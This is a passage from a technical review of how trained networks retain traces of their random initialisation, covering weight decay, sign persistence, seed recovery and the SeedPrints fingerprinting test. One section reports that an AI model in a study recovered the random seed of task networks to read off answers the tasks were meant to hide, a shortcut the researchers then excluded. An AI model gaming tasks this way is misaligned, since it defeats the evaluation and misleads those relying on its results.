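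This term can have either sign, so the third clock measures how far $D$ could move, not how much of its starting value is lost. Das and colleagues show the difference with an example that starts at (1, 6), where $D=-35$, and has a target of 1. Adam on the full data set moved $D$ only to about −27, because its steps shrank toward zero once the error reached zero. Adam on small batches with changing targets moved $D$ to about 0, as did SGD with changing targets.

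### Do the clocks match the experiments?

The influence of the starting weights fades as the decay clock increases. The clock is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate and the weight decay. At batch size 128, 300 epochs are about 93,750 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the clock is 0.94, and the spread was 17.4 points. With a weight decay of 0.005, the clock is 4.7, and the spread was below 1 point. These clock values ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate, which roughly halves them. After that correction, the two settings would leave 39% and 0.9% of the starting $D$ in the network $y=abx$.

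Other entries in the ablation provide a harder test of the formula. Dividing the learning rate by ten and multiplying the decay by ten leaves the formula's value at 0.94, and the spread was 18.5 points, close to the 17.4 from the first setting. At batch size 16 and the lowest learning rate, the spreads were 16.0, 6.6 and 2.8 points for values of 0.75, 3.75 and 7.5. The match isn't exact, since a different combination of settings that also gives 7.5 had a spread of only 0.4 points, but it is still good for a formula with nothing fitted to the data.

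The SGD clock explains why 5,000 epochs had so little effect. At batch size 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the clock is at 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At batch size 16 and a rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the spread without decay was 9.7 points. The results are similar at batch size 128 and a rate of 0.1, with the clock at 7.3 and a spread of 8.1 points.

Larger batches slow every clock if the number of epochs stays the same, because each epoch then has fewer steps. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 slows the decay and adaptive clocks by a factor of 8, and the SGD clock by a factor of 64 because the noise in each step also falls. Adam's spread grew only from 1.6 points at batch size 16 to 5.3 at 256.

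Das and colleagues also tracked forgetting during training. After every epoch, they fitted a straight line to validation accuracy against initialisation scale and recorded its slope. For slow SGD, the slope stayed near 0.1, or 10 points of accuracy per unit of scale, while for Adam, AdamW and Muon it fell by a factor of 10 to 100. When they plotted the slopes for SGD and for Adam against the matching clock instead of the epoch, the curves for the five batch sizes roughly overlapped.

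Comparing one clock with another makes less sense, because the decay clock is an exponent with a direct meaning, while the SGD clock has to be multiplied by an unknown amount of noise. The adaptive clock is closer to a distance, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. In the main grid at batch size 128, it comes to about 47 after accounting for the falling learning rate. That is nearly a thousand times the typical starting weight of a unit with 2,304 inputs, even at the largest scale. Weights rarely move in one direction throughout training, but they could still easily move far enough to overwrite their starting values. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their results, not as a theorem about networks like ResNet-9.

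### Starting from random labels

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) reported a much harsher test of the starting point. Liu and colleagues made several copies of each image, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy its own random label. They trained networks on these copies until the networks had memorised the labels, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training with the correct labels.

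They did this with four architectures and four image collections. Plain SGD usually reached 100% training accuracy from either kind of start, but its test accuracy could be up to 40 points lower after the random labels. The full results for one network, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, separate the effects of augmentation, weight decay and momentum:

| Added to plain SGD | From random weights | From random-label weights |
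|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each addition alone closed most of the 29-point gap, and any two together reduced it to less than a point. Liu and colleagues emphasise explicit regularisation (methods such as weight decay and data augmentation that favour simpler solutions), but momentum alone closed at least as much of the gap. Das and colleagues found that momentum barely helped at the same batch size, probably because their learning rate was a hundredth of the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues started with.

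Plain SGD stayed close to the random-label weights, moving about 0.2 times the length of its final weight vector. The full recipe moved 12.4 times the length of its final weight vector. This ratio is large mostly because the weights shrank during training, since the starting weights must have been at least 11 times as long as the final ones.

These starting weights encode a great deal of wrong information, and a random generator would be unlikely to produce them. The experiment shows that the harm from such a start can persist under plain SGD even at a normal learning rate, and that a standard training recipe can remove it.

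### Larger networks

Das and colleagues worked only with CIFAR-10 and name language models as one of the most pressing extensions. Two studies of language models have varied the initialisation scale, but both used AdamW and neither repeated the comparison of optimisers. Based on the image experiments, we would expect AdamW to erase most of the effect.

In *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training*, Owen, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using six scales for the starting weights, with typical values from 0.006 to 0.03. The average score on seven benchmarks was lowest at the largest scale (48.5) and highest at 0.008 (50.5). At the usual scale of 0.02, it was 49.8. They give only one score per scale, so chance may account for some of the 2-point difference. Their scales also cover only a fivefold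 range, compared with a 25-fold range for Das and colleagues.

AdamW's steps are a more likely reason for this small difference than weight decay, if the clocks apply to language models at all. Training took about 12,100 steps at an average learning rate of roughly 0.00033, so the learning rates add up to about 4. That total is the adaptive clock, and it is more than a hundred times the largest typical starting weight. Multiplying it by the decay of 0.1 gives a decay clock of only 0.4, which is probably too low to explain the small difference, because slow SGD on CIFAR-10 still had a spread of 21 points at a similar value.

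In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range, comparing starting weights of the standard size, $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ inputs, with weights of size $1/n$. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, these sizes are 0.022 and 0.0005. Compared with the standard size, the smaller weights lowered the loss on held-out text by about 0.05 for a model with 0.1 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 1.5 billion.

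Hang and colleagues traced this apparent fading of memory with model size to two details of the architecture. The first is in the normalisation layers, which divide by the typical size of their inputs and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With very small starting weights, the usual constant was larger than the quantity it was added to, so it distorted the normalisation. Reducing the constant lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 with small starting weights and by 0.001 with standard ones. The second is in the attention layers, where small starting weights caused the model to direct too much attention to the first token of a text. Adding gates that can turn down the output of each attention head lowered the loss by a further 0.047 with small starting weights and 0.004 with standard ones.

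Together these changes imply a gap of about 0.08 between the two starting scales. The average score over eight benchmarks was 25.0% from the small start and 22.5% from the standard one. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, showed a similar pattern at sizes up to 3.2 billion total weights. Starting weights even smaller than $1/n$ made the loss worse again.

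So the initialisation scale can still matter with AdamW, and a small change in architecture can reveal an effect that seemed to have disappeared. But these models saw their training text only once and never came close to fitting it perfectly. The smaller weights may have given them an early advantage that would shrink with longer training, whereas the slow SGD networks kept their differences for thousands of epochs after fitting the data.

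## How much of the starting values can be read from the finished weights?

Networks with the same test accuracy can differ in how closely their weights still resemble their starting values. We can measure the resemblance by comparing each trained weight with its own initial value. The training recipe alone determines how far weight decay shrinks a starting value, so the shrunken value serves as a baseline for this comparison.

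### What decay leaves

Each training step multiplies a weight by $1-\eta_t\lambda$ and adds an update $u_t$, which comes from the gradient. After $T$ steps,

$$w_T=\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\Big]w_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(1-\eta_s\lambda)\Big]u_t .$$

The first term is the direct share, which is the starting value multiplied by all the decay since. Because $\eta_t\lambda$ is tiny, each factor is very nearly $e^{-\eta_t\lambda}$, and the surviving fraction of the starting value is about

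$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t\eta_t\Big).$$

The exponent contains the decay clock of Das and colleagues.

Suppose AdamW trains a language model for 500,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a mean learning rate of 0.000165. The learning rates add up to 82.5, and multiplying by the decay gives an exponent of −8.25, so the surviving fraction is about 0.00026. A starting value of 0.02 contributes only about 0.000005 to the finished weight.

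If an image network is trained for 62,500 steps using SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a mean learning rate of 0.05, the exponent without momentum is −1.56, and 21% of the starting value remains. With momentum of 0.9, only about 0.0000002 of it remains. The usual form of SGD adds the decay to the gradient before computing the running average, so each step's decay is applied again at 0.9 of its strength on the next step, at 0.81 on the one after, and so on, adding up to ten times the original amount. AdamW applies its decay outside the running average, so momentum doesn't multiply it. The settings with momentum are close to the tuned recipe for which Das and colleagues found an accuracy spread of 0.0 points.

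A direct share as small as 0.00026 could be enough to identify the seed of a large model. Two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.00003 in magnitude. If the finished weights are about as large as the starting ones, the direct share alone would give a correlation of 0.00026, eight times that chance level. The same method would not work with the momentum recipe on ResNet-9, because the network has only 6.6 million weights, which puts the chance level at 0.0004.

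### Why a tiny direct share can go with a strong memory

The second term of the formula also depends on the starting weights, because every gradient depends on the weights at that step. The network $y=abx$ from the section on theory shows how much this can matter. Suppose it is trained to output 1 for the input 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01. A start at (0.5, 0.5) ends at about (0.995, 0.995), and a start at (−0.5, −0.5) ends at about (−0.995, −0.995). After 10,000 steps the direct share is only 0.00005 of the starting value, yet both weights still have their original signs. Longer training would shrink the direct share further but not change the signs, because the gradient keeps pushing positive weights up and negative weights down, away from zero.

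The direct share can also overestimate the memory in the weights. In the two-weight network of the first section, which has no decay, the direct share is the whole starting value, but training still erases the starting sum because the updates cancel it. The direct share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that memory.

Decay shrinks old updates at the same rate as the starting values. If the learning rate in the AdamW example were constant, an update made 60,000 steps before the end would keep 37% of its size, and one made 300,000 steps before the end would keep less than 1%. The finished weights therefore consist almost entirely of fairly recent updates. Such a model can keep a strong memory of its start only as $y=abx$ does, with new updates repeatedly recreating a pattern left by earlier ones.

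### A letter stamped into the starting weights

Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, gave an early demonstration that a pattern in the starting weights can survive training. They set many of the weights between two hidden layers of 512 units each to zero, so that the remaining random values formed the letter "a" when they displayed the matrix as an image. Then they trained the network with SGD on HASYv2, a collection of about 150,000 handwritten symbols in 369 classes. After 1,000 epochs the letter was still clearly visible. Networks with and without such a pattern reached about the same training loss.

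The starting weights inside the letter had a typical size of 0.044, so the letter could stay visible only if training moved most weights by clearly less than that. Jesus and colleagues plotted finished weights against starting weights and found that the most common finished value for a given starting value was that same value. Weights that started large tended to grow further in the same direction.

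Smaller networks behaved differently. With 256 units per layer the letter faded, and it disappeared when the loss suddenly shot up late in training. On HASYv2, networks above a threshold of about 300 units per layer never diverged in this way. Jesus and colleagues measured the distance from the start as

$$\text{RMSD}(t)=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big[w_j(t)-w_j(0)\big]^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of weights. Large networks that trained well stayed close to their starting weights by this measure, while small ones that trained badly moved a long way. From this they suggested that SGD can find good solutions only near its starting point.

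That suggestion was too general. They trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 and mentioned no weight decay, so nothing pulled the weights steadily away from their starting values. Liu and colleagues had already found that SGD with weight decay, momentum and data augmentation could reach a good solution far from the starting weights.

A fair comparison between widths would also divide the RMSD by the typical size of the starting weights, which is 0.32 between hidden layers of 10 units and 0.032 between layers of 1,000. If the RMSD were ten times smaller in the wider network, its weights would have moved just as far relative to their starting size, whereas the lazy regime predicts less relative movement in wider networks.

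How far the weights move during training is also a poor measure of how much information about their starting values is lost. If weight decay alone shrank every weight to 21% of its starting value, the weight vector would have moved by 79% of its starting length, but dividing each weight by 0.21 would still recover its starting value.

### Most signs stay as they were

A weight's sign is its coarsest feature, and uniform shrinking never changes it. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, studied signs because they limit compression. Methods that store a network in less than one bit per weight can compress the magnitudes, but the signs look random and seem to need a full bit each. Ordinary file compressors saved at most about 4% on the signs of a trained ResNet18 and 3% on those of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. This is what we would expect if most signs were unchanged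 from their random initialisation, but signs that training had thoroughly changed might look random too.

To distinguish the two, Sakai and Ichikawa tracked the flip ratio, the fraction of weights whose current sign differs from their starting sign:

$$\text{flip}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{sign}w_i(t)\neq\operatorname{sign}w_i(0)\big].$$

If training had erased all trace of the starting signs, the ratio would be about 0.5, because two unrelated random signs differ half the time. For weights that follow a bell curve, a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 between starting and finished weights, and a ratio of 0.4 to a correlation of 0.31. A direct share of 0.00026 alone would give a ratio of 0.4999.

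Sakai and Ichikawa trained a transformer with 12 blocks for 5,000 steps to predict the next token in synthetic sequences. They tracked the fraction of weights whose sign had changed since the start, separately for the token embeddings, each block and the output layer. The fractions rose early and then levelled off, typically "well below 0.5", so most signs survived. The paper gives no figures for individual layers, so early and late layers can't be compared precisely.

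This run used Adam, with no weight decay listed. Their other experiments are similarly gentle on the starting values:

| Run | Optimiser and decay | Length | Surviving fraction of starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip ratio, 12-block transformer | Adam, none listed | 5,000 steps | 1 without decay |
| Repeated flips, small character model | AdamW, value not given | 2,000 steps | about 0.82 or more for a decay up to 0.1 |
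| Sweep over model sizes | AdamW, 0.01 | 1,000 steps | 0.997 |
| Pythia-1B | not given | 300 billion tokens | unknown |

The first three runs cannot show whether signs would persist through a long run in which decay removes nearly all of the direct share. Only the result for Pythia, the family of language models with published checkpoints, is relevant to that question.

### Why a sign rarely changes more than once

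A weight has to cross zero to change sign. If no single step changes the weight by more than $\Delta$, the values just before and just after the crossing are at most $\Delta$ apart and on opposite sides of zero, so at least one of them is within $\Delta$ of zero. A weight that never comes that close to zero therefore keeps its sign.

This argument is sound but explains little by itself, because weights can easily reach the band. At 0.0003 per step, a weight that starts at 0.02 reaches zero in 67 steps if every step moves it toward zero. Sakai and Ichikawa also prove that a weight can reach the band only if it started no farther away than its steps could carry it in total. Over 1,000 steps of 0.0003, that distance is 0.3, which is 15 times a typical starting weight, so this condition excludes almost no weights. The signs must survive because the steps of most weights partly cancel, or because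 the gradient pushes weights away from zero.

Their main theorem concerns repeated flips. It counts an effective flip when a weight leaves the region beyond a distance $\rho$ from zero, enters the band within $\epsilon$ of zero, and comes out beyond $\rho$ on the other side. The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that, except with a small probability $\delta$, no step is longer than $\epsilon$, so a weight can't jump over the band. The second is that a weight which has got back beyond $\rho$ returns to the band before training ends with a probability of at most $g$, where $g$ is below 1, whatever happened to it earlier. If $h$ is the probability of reaching the band for the first time, the number of effective flips $K$ satisfies

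$$P(K\ge k)\le h\,g^{\,k-1}+\delta .$$

The proof multiplies probabilities. A weight must visit the band at least $k$ times to flip $k$ times. The first visit has probability $h$, and each later visit has probability at most $g$ given the one before. With $h=0.16$ and $g=0.2$, and ignoring $\delta$, at most 16% of weights flip at least once, 3.2% at least twice, and 0.64% at least three times.

The theorem depends almost entirely on its second assumption. Sakai and Ichikawa prove that SGD satisfies it, but only under conditions far stricter than those in their experiments. The proof requires the margin $\rho-\epsilon$ to exceed a quantity that is at least $\sqrt{2R\sum_t\eta_t}$, where $R$ is the range over which the loss can vary. In their small character model the margin is 0.0009. Even with a loss range of only 2, training for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 makes the quantity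 at least 1.5. The bound is this loose because the proof allows each weight's gradient to be as large as the whole network's. Experiments therefore have to settle whether signs persist in practice, and the theorem mainly predicts the shape of the counts.

The counts roughly follow a geometric distribution. Sakai and Ichikawa sampled 200,000 weights of Pythia-1B and found no effective flip in 84.0% of them, one in 12.7% and two or more in 3.3%, which is very close to a geometric fit. In a convolutional image network, 91% of weights had no effective flip, but the fit was rougher. It predicted that 961 weights would flip twice, and 703 did.

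The 84% for Pythia differs from one minus the flip ratio because a weight that flips twice returns to its original sign. By the reported counts, about 13% of the sampled weights flipped an odd number of times and so ended with the opposite sign. That would be remarkable persistence for a model trained on 300 billion tokens, but the true share of changed signs may be higher. A count from saved checkpoints misses any weight that passed through the band after one checkpoint and before the next, and Sakai and Ichikawa don't say how far apart their checkpoints were. Comparing the signs in the first and last checkpoints would avoid this problem.

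### From 31 million to 12.9 billion weights

Sakai and Ichikawa also trained twelve transformers of different sizes to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. The fraction of weights with at least one effective flip fell by nearly a factor of ten from the smallest model to the largest, and in the largest models hardly any weight flipped twice. They conclude that starting signs are more persistent in larger models.

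The trend agrees with the theory of wide networks, in which each weight needs to move less. But these models had barely begun to learn. Each run took 1,000 steps, with one 64-character excerpt per step, so the model with 12.9 billion weights saw only 64,000 characters. We therefore can't infer from these runs how many signs a model of that size would keep through full training.

Rounding may also have kept some weights from changing. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With ordinary rounding, an update of less than half that gap leaves such a weight unchanged. The learning rate was 0.0003, so an Adam update smaller than about a fifth of the learning rate would not change a weight of typical starting size.

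The band is also a problem because it reached only 0.0001 to either side of zero, while Adam's first steps are about as long as the learning rate. A weight crossing zero at 0.0003 per step would jump over the band about a third of the time. The theorem rules out such jumps, and the count can miss them. Neither problem obviously explains the trend with size, since all twelve models shared the same settings, but both make the absolute numbers look more stable than they should.

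In smaller experiments, weights that had left the band returned to it less often with larger batches, and weight signs were least stable at a constant learning rate. Both results fit the SGD clock of Das and colleagues, which runs faster with small batches and high learning rates.

### Signs can be chosen in advance, or made to drift

Even if a network keeps most of the signs it starts with, the choice of signs may have little effect on its performance. Sakai and Ichikawa replaced the random signs with a highly regular pattern that a short formula can generate. To protect the pattern, they kept the starting weights away from zero and penalized small weights. In a language model with 0.3 million weights, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.22 to 5.61. With 512 million weights, the two perplexities were nearly equal, at 4.93 and 4.94. The larger network could evidently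 adjust its magnitudes enough to work with almost any signs.

They also stopped the signs from persisting by adding a penalty that pulled small weights towards zero with constant force. When they made the penalty extremely strong, signs flipped repeatedly and predictions became moderately worse. Ordinary weight decay has a much milder effect because its pull is proportional to the weight and so fades as the weight approaches zero. Decay alone never moves a weight across zero, but it can make a flip more likely because a smaller weight needs a smaller update to cross.

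### Recovering a seed from weights that never moved

Some weights, such as those attached to MNIST's black corner pixels, receive no gradient. Without weight decay, they keep their exact starting values, and even a few hundred of them can be enough to recover the entire initialisation. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, used this in the November 2026 study by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, who gave it small networks to analyse and modify directly through their weights.

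For early versions of some tasks, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani generated the starting weights from a 32-bit seed with the Mersenne Twister, a common random number generator. GPT-6 Astra tried to recover the seed 25 times and succeeded 15 times. With the seed, it could regenerate the starting weights and read off answers the task was supposed to hide. The researchers excluded these solutions and rebuilt the tasks. On one rebuilt task, which asked for the names of a classifier's shuffled outputs, the success rate fell from four out of five to zero out of five.

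The most elaborate recovery used linear algebra on bits. The generator's internal state has 624 words of 32 bits each, or 19,968 bits in all. The generator produces each output by shifting these bits, masking some of them and combining them with exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Every output bit is therefore a sum of certain state bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

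The program that set up the network took the last 24 bits of each output, treated them as a fraction $u$ between 0 and 1, and set the weight to

$$w=\frac{2u-1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the unit. The possible starting weights thus form a grid of $2^{24}$ evenly spaced values. An untouched weight still lies on this grid, and its position there gives back all 24 bits. Each bit supplies one linear equation about the generator's state, so 833 untouched weights supply 833 × 24 = 19,992 equations.

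That is 24 more than the number of unknowns, but it isn't enough, because some of the equations repeat information in others. The last 31 bits of the first state word affect only the first output, so 24-bit readings can't determine all of them, however many later weights are available. The generator's update rule supplies 31 more equations. It rewrites the 624 words in order, so it uses the new value of the first word when it updates the last. This ties each of the 31 bits to known positions in two other words. The full system has 20,023 equations, of which 19,968 are independent, exactly enough to determine every bit of the state.

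The remaining steps run the generator backwards to recover the seed. This is possible because both the generator's update and the rule that expands the seed into the initial state are reversible. The expansion rule multiplies by an odd number, and every odd number has an inverse in 32-bit arithmetic. Once GPT-6 Astra had the seed, it could regenerate every starting weight, including those that training had changed too much to recognize.

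On other networks it tried seeds one after another, at several million per second, and found the right one twice, after 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion attempts. This brute-force search needs only enough weights left unchanged by training to recognise a match. In another task, though, three scans of all 4.3 billion seeds found nothing.

Both methods require weights that training left alone, and knowledge of which generator was used and exactly how the program turned the generator's output into weights. The linear method is more demanding. It would have fewer bits per weight to work with in a 16-bit file, and weights drawn from a bell curve usually depend on the generator's bits in a more complicated way. Weight decay is less of an obstacle if its size is known. In one network, decay had multiplied the weights without gradients by 0.9999995 at each of 392 steps, leaving them at 99.98% of their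 earlier values, and GPT-6 Astra undid the shrinkage one step at a time.

### Tokens that a language model never saw

Language models can contain untouched weights too. A model looks up each input token in a table, where the token's row is a list of numbers called an embedding. If a token in the vocabulary never occurs in the training text, the loss has no gradient for its row. The row keeps its random starting values if the training recipe exempts embeddings from weight decay. Otherwise, decay shrinks the values and only the direct share remains. With the AdamW settings above, a starting value of 0.02 would shrink to 0.000005. The row would then be much smaller than the rows of common tokens, but every entry would keep its sign and its size relative to the others, as long as the number format can record them.

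The output layer is different. Training lowers the probability of every token except the correct next one, so even a token that never occurs gets a gradient there. Some models use the same table for input and output, so none of their rows stays untouched.

Tokens that occur only rarely can still lose their starting values quickly under Adam. With its default averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, one isolated gradient late in training moves each weight in the token's row by about 32 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.000165, this is 0.005, or a quarter of a typical starting value of 0.02. A few dozen scattered appearances could therefore overwrite most of the row. Plain gradient descent would preserve rare rows for much longer, as in Kunstner and Bach's word-prediction model.

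An untouched embedding has no effect on text that lacks its token. If a user enters the token, the model processes a vector that still has its random starting values, so its output may depend on the seed.

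## Can a trained language model be traced to its random seed?

Recovering a seed exactly requires weights that training did not change. Training changes most of a language model's weights, so tracing a finished model to its seed usually means looking for a fainter, statistical trace. One place to look is the model's outputs, because a transformer has its own tendency to favor some outputs over others before it has seen any text.

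### The favourite tokens of an untrained model

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrained transformers choose every token in their vocabulary about equally often as the next one, as might be expected when the input is random. They fed the models thousands of strings of random tokens and counted the choices, using three architectures, two seeds and three string lengths.

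| Untrained model | Strings for which it chose its favourite token | Same favourite at all three lengths? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion weights | 4.0–10.2% | Yes, for both seeds |
| GPT-2 style, small | 2.6–6.8% | For one seed of two |
| LLaMA-2 style, small | 0.06–0.09% | No |

An even spread over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give each token 0.002%. The largest model always favoured token 23,062 when initialised with seed 42, and token 20,694 with seed 43. Li and colleagues used the same token embeddings and output layer for both seeds, so the difference came from the random weights in between.

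They call the preference robust across architectures, which overstates the result in the last row. There, the favourite token ranked first for six to nine of 10,000 strings, while by chance alone the most successful token would rank first for about four or five.

### Why unrelated inputs end up pointing the same way

A transformer scores each token by how well the last hidden vector lines up with that token's row in the output layer. If the hidden vectors for all inputs point in roughly the same direction, the same few tokens keep scoring highest. Li and colleagues tested 100 untrained models. In 76 of them, the token that best matched the average direction was also the one the model predicted most often.

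The shared direction comes from the activation function, the fixed function that each hidden unit applies to its total. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so its average output is positive whatever the input. Suppose the totals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the ReLU, their mean is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, and their mean square is ½. For two unrelated inputs, the expected cosine similarity between the two lists of outputs is therefore

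$$\frac{(1/\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{1/2}=\frac1\pi\approx 0.32 .$$

The next matrix of random weights maps this common positive part to a direction that depends on the seed. A symmetric function such as tanh returns negative and positive values equally often, so its average output is zero and no common part appears.

Attention then makes the pull much stronger. Before training, it does little more than average the vectors of the tokens so far. Averaging $T$ vectors leaves their common part alone but divides the squared length of their individual parts by about $T$, and the similarity between two strings rises to

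$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}.$$

Li and colleagues measured this on simplified layers. One ReLU layer gave a similarity of 0.31 between unrelated inputs. Adding a second ReLU layer raised it to 0.49, while adding an attention layer instead raised it to 0.98, as the formula predicts for strings of 128 tokens.

The effect is weaker in complete models, whose skip connections carry the original input past each layer. A 12-layer GPT-2-style model had a similarity of 0.46. Without its attention layers, the similarity fell to 0.25, and with attention layers alone it was nearly zero. Attention therefore amplifies the common direction but can't create it.

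LLaMA models use a gated activation, which multiplies each unit's output by another random number that is as often negative as positive. The product averages about zero, so the argument for $1/\pi$ does not apply. This is probably why the small LLaMA-2-style model had hardly any favourites.

### How the SeedPrints test works

Training almost completely changes which tokens a model is most likely to predict, since the model has to learn which words follow which. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler trace of the seed that might survive training. Their test compares two models, such as a trained model and a candidate set of starting weights, to see whether their outputs rise and fall together on meaningless inputs.

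1. Give both models the same random inputs. These are strings of random vectors in place of token embeddings, so that no input can match a text the trained model has memorised.
2. Average each output dimension over all the inputs. A dimension is either one token's score or one number in the last hidden layer. List the most extreme dimensions for each model and keep those that appear on both lists.
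3. For each shared dimension, compute the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
4. Repeat the calculation on two tables of random numbers. If the models' correlations are significantly higher than the random ones, with a p-value below 0.01, declare a common origin.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. The rank correlation is Kendall's, which takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both models put them in the same order:

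$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

If three inputs get the values 5, 2 and 1 from one model and 9, 3 and 4 from the other, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau$ is 1/3.

Published descriptions of step 2 disagree. In 2025, Tong and colleagues kept the dimensions with the lowest averages. They reasoned that training raises the correct token's score and lowers all the others, so the least-favoured dimensions should be more stable. Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on SeedPrints, describe the same test using the dimensions with the highest averages. Yet both papers report identical p-values for the hidden layer. Opposite choices of dimensions are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one description probably doesn't match the code that produced them.

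### Four seeds and ten billion tokens

Tong and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models with 12 layers from four seeds. Each saw about 10 billion tokens of web text, and all four saw them in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They did the same with Qwen-style models. (Qwen is a family of Chinese language models.)

| Comparison | Output compared | p-values, LLaMA style | p-values, Qwen style |
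|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model and its own start | Token scores | 0.002 to 0.006 | 0.0001 to 0.002 |
| Trained model and its own start | Hidden layer | $4\times10^{-10}$ to 0.0006 | $10^{-24}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$ |
| Trained model and another seed's start | Hidden layer | 0.035 to 0.43 | 0.026 to 0.29 |

Every trained model matched its own starting weights, and none matched those from another seed. However, Tong and colleagues report only four mismatched comparisons for each architecture, out of the twelve possible with four models and four sets of starting weights.

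Because all four models shared their data and its order, the trace must come from the starting weights.

Tong and colleagues (2026) extended the evaluation to large-scale pretraining in the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and report that the signal remained detectable. The extension matters because 10 billion tokens is a short training run for a language model.

### How a correlation of 0.006 can be reliable

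The trace is extremely faint. When Tong and colleagues tracked one model's favoured and disfavoured tokens through training, the rank correlation with the untrained model settled at about 0.006. If that is Kendall's measure, the trained and untrained models put 50.3% of input pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For one token, this would mean nothing. With 10,000 random inputs, the correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about

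$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{9\times 10{,}000}}\approx 0.0067,$$

so a single value of 0.006 is well within chance. But the test averages over many dimensions. With 50 independent ones, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.0067/√50, or about 0.0009, and an average of 0.006 is more than six times that. The random baseline in step 4 has noise of its own, which brings the figure down to about 4.5. That is still a p-value of a few in a million.

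The calculation assumes that the dimensions vary independently. If they are correlated, 50 dimensions carry less information than 50 independent measurements, and the p-values come out too small.

The trace can be weak even when the p-value is small. A correlation of 0.006 has no visible effect on anything the model writes. It can support a claim about the model's origin only because a tester can run thousands of inputs through both models and combine the results.

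### Checking a seed or finding one

The test checks whether a candidate set of starting weights fits the trained model. An investigator needs those weights, or the seed and the exact code that turned it into weights. Finding an unknown seed is much harder. There are 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, and if each wrong seed had a 1% chance of passing by accident, a complete search would return about 43 million false matches along with the right one.

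Stricter thresholds would help for some models. Only one or two wrong seeds in the whole range should score as well as the best LLaMA-style result, but more than two million should score as well as the worst. The Qwen-style results are strong enough to single out one seed, if p-values that small are accurate. Testing each candidate seed would still require building a model and running thousands of inputs through it.

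Comparing weights directly may work better, and one of the baseline tests in the SeedPrints paper hints at this. Tong and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between all the weights of each trained LLaMA-style model and its own starting weights. It was 0.58 for all four seeds, which they counted as a failure because the rule they had adopted for this baseline required at least 0.8.

That rule is sensible for recognising copies but far too strict for recognising starting weights. In the same paper, trained models from different seeds scored only 0.30 and 0.33. Unrelated models don't score zero here, probably because many normalisation weights start at exactly 1 in every model. The paper's table doesn't compare a trained model with another seed's starting weights, which would settle the matter. If that score were also near 0.3, seeds would be far easier to identify from these models'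 weights than from their outputs.

### Is a table of random numbers the right baseline?

Step 4 treats two unrelated models as two tables of independent random numbers. Li and colleagues checked this on about 2,500 pairs of untrained models and found that the correlations closely followed a bell curve centred on zero. This supports the baseline for untrained models but does not show whether it also suits trained ones.

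The p-values for different seeds give some reason for doubt, because they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the baseline is correct. For the hidden layer of Qwen-style models, Tong and colleagues report eight comparisons between different seeds, and all eight t-test p-values are below 0.5. Eight independent values would all fall below 0.5 once in 256 times. The odds are less extreme here because some of the comparisons share models, but seven of the eight values for LLaMA-style models are also below 0.5.

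Unrelated models may therefore be slightly more alike than the random tables. One possible reason is that both models receive the same random vectors, and their skip connections carry part of each vector straight to the last layer. The same dimension could then rise and fall together in any two models of this design. Even a tiny effect would matter because the signal is only 0.006.

A better test would be easy to run, because creating an untrained model takes almost no compute. An investigator could generate starting weights from 10,000 decoy seeds, compare the trained model with each set, and see where the true starting weights rank. This would require no assumption about random tables, and it would directly measure how often a wrong seed passes.

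### A parent is not a seed

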